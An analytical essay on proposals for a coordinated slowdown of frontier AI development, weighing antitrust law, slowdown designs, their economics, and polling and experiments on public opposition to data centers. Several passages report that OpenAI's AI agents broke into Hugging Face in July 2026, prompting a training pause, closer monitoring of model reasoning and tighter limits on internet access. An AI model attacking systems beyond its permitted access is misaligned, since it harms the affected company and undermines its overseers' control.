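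A safety motive does not by itself make an agreement between competitors legal. The US National Society of Professional Engineers once barred its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978 because antitrust law does not let competitors decide for themselves that competition is harmful.

A coordinated slowdown resembles a cartel economically as well as legally. In both, members gain if everyone holds back, but each is tempted to cheat, which is the prisoner's dilemma that Axios described. A cartel also needs a way to detect cheating. Embedded evaluators would provide one for a slowdown, which is why Amodei called them the key to verifying any commitment and why they might make an antitrust lawyer suspicious.

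Amodei acknowledged the problem in his September essay, writing that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks. Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. Both could be right, since rivals can share test methods at little legal risk but cannot agree on the pace of development without serious legal risk.

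On 18 September, six days after the essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI business. The Associated Press reported the case in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The subscribers argue that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown was itself an illegal agreement. On this view, Amodei publicly made an offer, his rivals publicly accepted it, and customers would get weaker models as a result.

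The subscribers face two large obstacles. Since 2007 the Supreme Court has required plaintiffs to give facts that suggest a real agreement, because companies often behave alike without one. The court also confirmed in 1965, in the dispute between the small and large coal mines, that competitors may lobby the government together, even for rules that would hurt their rivals. Much of what Amodei wrote was a request to governments, but the protection for lobbying would not cover a private agreement or a joint decision to delay a product.

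The White House accord does not remove the antitrust risk. The companies promised to hold regular meetings, and only Congress, not the president, can exempt them from the Sherman Act. Even if the Justice Department declined to sue, customers could still sue for triple damages.

For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of antitrust specialists about a waiver. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their preference makes sense if the waiver might outlast its purpose. Officials can withdraw guidance that companies abuse, but Congress would have to repeal an exemption, against the lobbying of firms that had come to rely on it.

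### Four designs

A slowdown could limit how capable models become, how fast they improve, how much computing power goes into them, or who may build them. To show who would gain, the table measures capability in points, each equal to one month of progress at today's speed. The leading company has 100 points. The follower has 97, because Sebastian Raschka estimated in early December that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models sold to the public. The other assumptions in the table are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

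| Design | Leader after a year | Follower after a year | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 112 | 109 | 3 |
| Ceiling at 106 for everyone | 106 | 106 | 0 |
| Everyone limited to half speed | 106 | 103 | 3 |
| Training runs capped at the leader's present computing power, with better methods supplying half of all progress | 106 | 103 to 106 | 0 to 3 |
| Licence needed above 98 points, with a six-month wait; the leader already has one | 112 | 103 | 9 |

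Under the ceiling, the leader stops after six months and the follower catches up after nine. A company that starts a full year behind takes 18 months. Imitation is usually cheaper than invention, so followers might catch up sooner.

The growth limit keeps the gap at three points but makes it last longer. At half speed the follower needs six months to cover three points, so a three-month lead becomes a six-month lead. Customers would pay extra for the better model throughout. Amodei's proposals are mostly growth limits, and OpenAI's is a ceiling that rises in steps. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) described Anthropic as winning the race, so the leading company has proposed the design that would keep it in the lead. This is better evidence for the entrenchment claim than anything in the state bills or Anthropic's lobbying reports.

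Amodei himself wrote, as reassurance, that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage" or America's lead. He had to offer something like this, because a company that expected to lose its lead would not agree to slow down. But he also had a reason for limiting speed that has nothing to do with market share. If the danger is that AI improves itself faster than people can check it, a limit on speed is the obvious remedy, and a ceiling would matter less.

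A rising ceiling could also favour the leaders if each company's limit rose only when that company met the milestone. The company with the largest safety team would probably get there first and have the next level to itself until its rivals met the milestone too. If the whole industry had to move together, the slowest company could hold everyone back. Who benefits from OpenAI's plan would depend heavily on which rule applied.

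Who gains from a cap on computing power depends on how the leader gained its three points. The follower could close the gap by buying chips up to the limit if the points came from more chips, but not if they came from better methods. A cap would hurt companies that had built enormous data centres to catch up, and help companies with good methods but little money. If officials counted the chips used for reinforcement learning, the cap would cover that too, which would avoid Kaplan's objection to a limit on perplexity.

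A licence to enter is the only one of the four that makes the gap wider than it would have been without a slowdown, because the leader in the example does not have to wait. Amodei's June plan, which he modelled on aircraft certification, avoids this by requiring tests of each powerful model, including Anthropic's own, so every company would have to wait. Delay would still hurt a newcomer more, since the leader could keep selling its older models in the meantime. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, notes that Amodei has repeatedly asked lawmakers to lower the hurdles for young companies away from the frontier. That helps most startups, but not a company at 97 points that is trying to pass 98.

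All four designs assume that the follower complies. Amodei's second step covers companies in democratic countries, but the best open-weight model is Chinese. If American companies went at half speed and Kimi's developer at full speed, the three-point American lead would disappear in six months, and after a year the Chinese model would be three points ahead. The leading American companies would therefore lose their position unless something also slowed the Chinese companies. In the same month as the staff letter, Amodei had called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations", and his November essay supported both talks with China and maintaining export controls.

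A sceptic would say that this package protects Anthropic from every competitor. It is also the only version of a slowdown that a sincere believer in Anthropic's position could accept, since Amodei thinks it would be dangerous for authoritarian states to build the most powerful AI first. Either motive would lead to the same policy, so the policy is not evidence for one over the other.

Raschka's three-month gap is between public models. If the leading companies have stronger unreleased models, their real lead is longer, and a ceiling would take more from them than the table suggests.

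### The money a slowdown would save

Slowing down also saves money, and a shared slowdown saves more than it costs if customers keep paying. A hypothetical leading developer with $60 billion in yearly revenue might spend $20 billion running its models for customers and $25 billion developing new ones, leaving $15 billion.

If a growth limit halves development spending for everyone, the leader's rivals are no closer, so it can keep its prices, and its profit rises to $27.5 billion. If a ceiling instead cuts development spending to $5 billion, but rivals catch up and prices fall by a third, the leader's revenue drops to $40 billion. After running costs and development, it is left with $15 billion, the same as with no limit, because the whole saving has gone to customers through lower prices.

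This is the best commercial case for the leaders to want a slowdown, and it fits what one would expect of a cartel. But it leaves out revenue growth, which comes partly from selling customers better models. In the example, a growth limit stops being profitable once slower progress leaves yearly revenue about a fifth lower than it would have been. A company growing as quickly as Anthropic could plausibly lose that much.

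Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares when Amodei published his September essay. Investors pay for future growth, and he was telling them that growth should be slower. He may have thought they would welcome a truce in an expensive race, or that they would not believe he meant it.

### Why Nvidia and Meta might object

The growth limit saves the leader $12.5 billion, mostly money it would have spent on computing, and Nvidia sells most of the chips. Any of the four designs could reduce Nvidia's sales, and a cap on computing power would do so directly. Huang therefore has a commercial reason to oppose a slowdown, whatever he thinks of the danger. Nvidia would also prefer many customers to a few licensed ones, which could bargain harder and are increasingly designing their own chips.

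Meta has spent heavily to catch up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An equal growth limit would keep it behind them, and a cap on computing power would leave some of its data centres unused, but a ceiling on capability would help it catch up. If Zuckerberg's opposition came only from Meta's commercial interest, he would probably resist Amodei's limits on speed more strongly than OpenAI's limits on capability. His general opposition may also reflect doubts about the danger, or a dislike of letting competitors inspect one another's plans.

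Musk's support is harder to explain by commercial interest, because his AI company is not the leader. But his record suggests that it is easy to support a slowdown before any rule requires one. In 2023 he signed the letter asking for a six-month pause, and less than four months later he announced xAI.

### "Who should pace the frontier?"

Karpf, who has written about technology executives' manifestos for years, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives were driving a race to the bottom, but objected to Amodei's role in stopping it. Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI, was preparing to go public, was talking of a $30 trillion market and had been profitable for two quarters in a row. Karpf was willing to suppose, at least for argument's sake, that Amodei's worry was genuine, but he argued that someone ahead in the race should still not set its speed.

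Part of Amodei's reply to Karpf is his own proposals, which would place outsiders inside the companies and ask legislatures to set the rules. They are a better answer than the accord, which leaves the companies to police themselves. They would be a stronger answer if Anthropic's lobbyists had asked for the same things in October.

The timing also invites suspicion. When others proposed a pause in 2023, Anthropic was behind OpenAI, and Amodei now says that the idea "made little sense back then". By the time he wanted to slow down, Anthropic was ahead. He argues that the 2023 models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour, whereas researchers can learn a lot from current models, and spending an extra year or two doing so could greatly reduce the risk. This argument is reasonable, and the break-in at Hugging Face gave him a reason that did not exist in 2023, but a commercial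 motive fits the dates equally well.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticized Amodei from the other direction. He found it frustrating that Amodei always opens with AI's great potential and asserts, without argument, that things will go well if everyone does their job.

In his second essay, Amodei admits to a conflict in his position. He hopes to improve the industry by example, which he calls a "Race to the Top", and concedes that this works better for the company in front, although being in front also speeds up the field. So both his theory of safety and his shareholders' interests favor Anthropic taking the lead. He says that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. The step it took alone this time, admitting evaluators, is a much smaller sacrifice than slowing down.

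OpenAI slowed down alone, at least for a while. It paused work on its top models in September, and on September 28 it halted the rollout of a new one over safety concerns. Altman told CNBC the next day that pacing "includes sometimes not training a model". The pause is better evidence of belief than anything in Amodei's essays, because a company that stops while its rivals continue puts itself at a disadvantage. But OpenAI's agents had just broken into another company, which gave it reasons to stop that were unrelated to extinction.

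## Public opposition to AI and the industry's growth

Warnings of catastrophe could also hurt AI companies without any law or pact to slow down, by making people dislike AI. Gavin Baker, the investor who criticised Dario Amodei on Sacks's podcast in August 2026, made this argument there and on X. This is the strongest form of the hampering claim, because thresholds that spare startups the cost of complying with a law cannot protect the industry from public hostility.

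Baker argues that Amodei's warnings helped turn Americans against AI, and that people who dislike AI then fight the construction of data centers, the buildings full of chips where companies train and run their models. According to Kahn, Baker worried that this mood was making business difficult and would endanger American leadership. Benzinga's *Anthropic Left as the Only Private Company in the World* reports that he also thought Amodei's push for regulation had failed and could now add to the opposition to data centers. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Says He’s Not an AI Pessimist* quotes Baker asking Amodei to become "a more positive advocate for his own industry".

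Amodei conceded that AI's unpopularity was a serious problem, but he did not think that he or any other AI leader had "primarily" caused it by talking about risks. Willison (2026) quotes the central passage of his reply, which calls the problem "fundamentally a crisis of trust". Amodei argued that people have distrusted companies, governments and the technology industry for decades, and that AI is only the latest target. He thought most people would find advertisements promising that AI will cure cancer deceptive, and that "the thing that will work is actually curing cancer". He also said that he talked about benefits as much as risks. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) adds that he blamed social media for cutting his remarks into gloomy clips.

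The word "primarily" leaves room for Baker to be partly right. Amodei's explanation is also incomplete, since decades-old distrust cannot by itself explain why opinion changed within a few months. Resilience's *Data centers have exposed big tech's trust deficit* (2026) argues that a data center was the first thing people who distrusted the companies could vote on, which could explain the timing.

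An article in Fortune (2026) supports Baker with a comparison to airlines, which learned that a company that talks about a fear becomes associated with it. It argues that Amodei's warnings reassured engineers, business customers and investors, who took them as a sign of diligence and would probably have trusted Anthropic anyway. The analogy is a plausible account of how a warning might backfire, but it does not measure anyone's opinion of AI.

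### What people told pollsters

Americans were about evenly divided over data centers in 2025. A national poll by the news site Heatmap, cited in *What AI Speaks for Your Community* (2025), found slightly more support than opposition. The later American figures in the table come from Lichtenberg (2026), *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. The five-country survey is from Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), *From Catastrophic to Concrete*.

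| Poll | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic Foundation, five countries, June 2025 | Whether AI will benefit humanity | 31% confident that it will |
| Heatmap, cited in 2025 | Support for data centers | 44% support, 42% oppose |
| Reuters/Ipsos, 2026 | Whether it is "a good thing to build data centers at a rapid rate" | 64% say it is not |
| Reuters/Ipsos, 2026 | Higher electricity rates | 77% worried |
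| Gallup and Economist/YouGov, 2026 | A data center in the local area | At least 71% opposed in each |

Someone who would accept data centers if companies built them slowly could still object to a "rapid rate", so the Reuters/Ipsos figure probably overstates opposition to data centers in general. Polls also tend to find more opposition to a local project than to a whole industry. But the shift toward opposition is too large for wording alone to explain. Lichtenberg reports that Heatmap, Gallup and the polling firm Echelon Insights all dated it to February and March 2026, when a roughly even three-way split became majority opposition.

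Few of the reasons people give for opposing AI concern extinction. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, list electricity bills, water use, huge warehouse-like buildings and fear of losing jobs. *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026) sorted Reddit posts against data centers by theme. The largest group, 104 posts or 43 per cent, complained about water and electricity use. One compared an 800-megawatt project to adding a "new city" to the grid. Another 31 posts were about political opposition, including Bernie Sanders's call to halt construction nationwide. Sanders has cited AI developers' warnings in arguing for a pause, so some of these posts may reflect concern about catastrophe. Reddit users are not a representative sample of the public, but local campaigners give similar reasons. A resident quoted by Fortune (2026) complained that electricity customers, rather than the developer,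 would pay for new infrastructure.

However, people's stated reasons for opposing a data center may not be their real ones. A planning board can reject a project over its water supply but not because its chips might train a dangerous model, so a resident who fears AI has good reason to talk about water. Some of the complaints also lack support. Garimella, who has studied data centers for about a year, writes in *Some thoughts on the AI data center backlash* (2026) that they did not raise electricity bills through 2024 and lowered them in some places. He also says that roughly 70 per cent of people in both parties oppose data centers whether or not they live near one, which suggests that they object to more than local nuisance. Baker could therefore be right about the cause even though hardly anybody mentions extinction.

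Garimella blames a lack of trust, the small number of jobs that data centers provide, and the public's failure to see much value in AI. He also stresses that residents control the land and permits that technology companies need. Platformer puts more weight on the fear that AI will take people's jobs. If that fear is the main motive, Amodei may have contributed to the opposition. By Ma's account, he predicted that AI could eliminate up to half of white-collar jobs and later softened the message. Baker's case against Amodei is probably stronger for his warnings about unemployment than for his warnings about mass death or loss of control.

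Other defenders of the industry blamed China for the falling popularity of data centers, as Rogelberg (2026) describes in *From the Trump administration to Kevin O’Leary, there’s a new narrative*. Garimella rejects both Chinese bots and misinformation as explanations. False stories did circulate, including one Fortune (2026) found about Nvidia hiding small data centers outside new homes to "implant" people. The article attributes their spread to secretive planning and technical language in places where trust was already low.

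### Did the warnings come first?

The best-known warnings of 2023 and 2024 produced no visible backlash against data centers. Hinton left Google in May 2023, and hundreds of experts signed the extinction statement that month. A year later, Jan Leike, who worked on safety at OpenAI, resigned and complained publicly. Lichtenberg notes that organised opposition to data centers barely existed in those years. Trippenbach and colleagues found that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low throughout. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when the press reported suicides linked to chatbots.

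Jacob Coxon's post about companies "gambling with our lives" reached far more people than any earlier warning, but it cannot have turned opinion against data centers, because he wrote it in September 2026, about six months after that change. Lichtenberg suggests that the backlash helped the post spread by preparing people to hear the worst about AI companies. If so, Baker has cause and effect reversed, at least for the most famous warning.

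The timing does not rule out an effect from Amodei's own warnings. His 20,000-word essay on catastrophic risks appeared in late January 2026, and a safety researcher, Mrinank Sharma, resigned from Anthropic in February warning that "the world is in peril". Both came just before the polls moved. But Sharma's post drew about a million views in two days, compared with more than 100 million for Coxon's. Few Americans can have read an essay as long as Amodei's, so any effect it had would have had to come through news coverage.

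Repeated warnings might also have a gradual effect. Lichtenberg cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, whether or not it is true. Such an effect would be hard to detect from the timing of events. Still, one would expect it to have raised fear of catastrophe before 2026, whereas Trippenbach and colleagues found concern about losing control of AI steady at around 60 per cent across several polls.

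*Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compared surveys taken before and after the boom and found that the share of answers calling a use of AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 24 to 30 per cent. The effect of catastrophe warnings is hard to separate from other influences, because people also encountered chatbots between the two surveys. The uses they opposed most were in decisions about releasing prisoners, ending medical treatment and hiring, which have little to do with either chatbots or predictions of catastrophe.

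### Experiments with frightening messages

An experiment can isolate the effect of a warning by showing it to some people and not to others. The largest such experiment, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), was designed to test a different accusation. Critics on the left argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. Such a distraction would suit companies that want to avoid rules about those harms.

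Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI's catastrophic risks, another read about its present harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing style the same across groups. Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how much each would matter.

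The frightening headlines raised fear of catastrophe. People who read them rated AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe higher than the control group did, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 points in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the increase was 0.31 points, but this was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of effects they tested.

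The experiments showed no consistent sign that catastrophe headlines distract people from AI's present harms. In the first experiment, the headlines also increased belief in AI's capacity for present harm by 0.18 points. In the third, the increase was smaller and not significant after correction. The one result in the critics' favour came from the second experiment, where people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on the ten-point scale. That difference narrowly missed significance after correction, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. Participants thought present harms more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

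The experiment on newspaper readers is good evidence about the public, but part of the distraction claim concerns governments, and the experiment cannot rule that part out. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) argue in *The Stories We Govern By* that talk of inevitable doom shifts policy towards speculative dangers and narrows the options that officials consider. Their evidence is a close reading of three texts, one for each school of thought, so it shows what the writers wanted rather than what governments did. The European code of practice is a better example of what they fear, because it kept its duties on catastrophic risk while protections for human rights became optional, though the drafters may have had other reasons.

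The results are mixed for Baker. Reading five headlines raised fear by about a quarter of a point, and some of that fear may have spilled over into worries about present harms, which are closer to the concerns people raise about data centers. Years of such headlines might have a larger effect, or the effect of each might fade within days. The experiments included no questions about data centers and took place well before the public turned against data centers.

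Two smaller studies differ on how well warnings of extinction persuade people. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, a Harvard audience's median estimate of the risk from unrestrained AI rose from 50 to 70 per cent, and those who knew least about the subject shifted most. But the audience had chosen to attend a talk about AI risk, which few people will ever do. Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people and found that extinction was the least effective theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the most effective. They suggest this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and have no personal experience of an AI takeover. Several of the researchers work for groups that want stronger AI rules, and they consider the risk of extinction real, so they had no obvious reason to want this result.

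The studies suggest that catastrophe warnings have some effect on opinion, but probably a minor one compared with worries about jobs and children. A campaigner who wanted to turn Americans against AI would therefore do better to talk about those worries than about extinction.

### How much opposition has cost

The second step in Baker's argument, that public hostility damages the industry, has more evidence. Data Center Watch's *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE* reports that local opposition, moratoria and lawsuits blocked or delayed at least $156 billion of projects in 2025. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) reports at least 75 such projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026. The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 over the same quarter, according to Fortune's report on the figures.

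Politicians in both parties then moved to restrict data centers. In August, Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, a Democrat who had boasted of a $20 billion Amazon investment the year before, signed an order imposing strict conditions on data center developers. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, also moved to restrict construction. On 3 November, voters in eight states decided 42 local questions about data centers and opposed development every time. *Data Center Constructions in the United States* (2026) reports that the restrictive side won between 60 and 88 per cent of the vote, with a median of 77. Thirty-two of the votes were binding. Of the 38 places that could be matched to their 2024 vote, 29 had voted Republican.

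Places hold such votes when opposition is already strong, so these results are weak evidence about towns that never held one. But they show that the hostility crosses party lines, which makes it harder to blame on one executive whom many conservatives distrust.

VandeHei and Allen cite a Goldman Sachs estimate of about $600 billion for American AI investment in 2026, or $150 billion a quarter. The $130 billion is not directly comparable with that quarterly figure, because developers spend a project's announced value over several years. If every project in both counts had been permanently cancelled, and developers would otherwise have spent the $286 billion evenly over four years, the loss would be about $72 billion a year, or 12 per cent of Goldman's annual figure. The real loss is probably much smaller, because the counts combine delays with cancellations, a project in trouble in both periods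 may appear twice, and a developer who loses one site can often build on another. But the 2025 total also leaves out projects whose value was not disclosed.

Spending has meanwhile kept rising. In May, Fortune put the largest technology companies' AI spending for 2026 at nearly $700 billion. That is more than Goldman's figure for the whole country, presumably because the companies also build abroad. VandeHei and Allen report that six of them have nearly $1.5 trillion in purchase commitments, much of it for AI, and about $1.5 trillion more in lease obligations. Companies usually sign such contracts only when they expect to have somewhere to put the machines, but they signed many of these before the backlash grew.

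Between June and October 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Haiku 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's revenue had also multiplied since the end of 2025. This growth does not show that opposition is harmless, because any damage to computing capacity would appear late. Companies trained these models in data centers they had planned earlier, and a project that a town rejects in 2026 might not have opened until 2028.

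### Warnings and events

Some slowdowns in 2026 had little to do with public opinion, and their causes differ.

| Slowdown | What set it off | Role of catastrophe warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general sale for nine weeks | Its own tests of the model's hacking ability | Direct, since the company acted on a danger it was warning about |
| The Commerce Department limited foreign access to Fable 5 | A government decision during a feud with Anthropic | Likely, though officials had other motives |
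| OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks | Its models' attack on Hugging Face in July, and the risks of its unreleased Astra model | Indirect, through the company's safety framework |
| Towns blocked or delayed data centers | Complaints about water, bills and land | No clear sign |

Kahn reported in August that OpenAI had resumed some of its paused work after two weeks but was keeping some of its largest training runs on hold. It was adding closer monitoring of its models' written reasoning and tighter limits on their internet access. OpenAI paused partly because of the breach and partly because Astra, which it said had not taken part in the attack, posed "critical" cybersecurity risks under the company's own rules. Those rules exist because people at OpenAI had worried about dangerous models for years, so earlier warnings had some influence, though the breach alone was reason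 enough to stop and check.

The breach also changed public opinion. Fortune (2026) suggested that Coxon's message spread so widely partly because the attack had given people a concrete example of AI going wrong. Fear that rose after July may therefore be a response to something AI did, in which case a more optimistic tone from Amodei could not have prevented it.

### The comparison nobody can make

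Baker's claim depends on how much the AI industry would have grown if Amodei and others had not issued their warnings. If American AI investment would have reached $650 billion in 2026 without them, then the warnings reduced it by $50 billion, even though $600 billion is a record. If the warnings made nervous customers trust Anthropic more, or prompted companies to fix faults that would have caused a scandal, investment might have been lower without them. The growth figures are compatible with all of these possibilities.

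Better evidence could narrow the range. Researchers could repeat Hoes and Gilardi's design, ask participants whether they would support a data center in their own county, and ask again a month later to see whether the effect lasts. Pollsters who asked about data centers in September 2026 could compare people who had seen Coxon's post with similar people who had not. A jump in opposition only among those who had seen it would be the best support yet for Baker's claim.

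Comparisons between countries would also help. Readers in Britain, Canada and Australia see the same warnings at the same time, but construction starts on a different schedule in each country. If opposition rises in all of them after a prominent warning, the warnings are probably driving it. If it follows construction instead, local effects are the better explanation. Developers could settle part of the second question by publishing why each project failed, because a project that lost its financing or could not get a grid connection in time should not be counted as damage done by public opinion.
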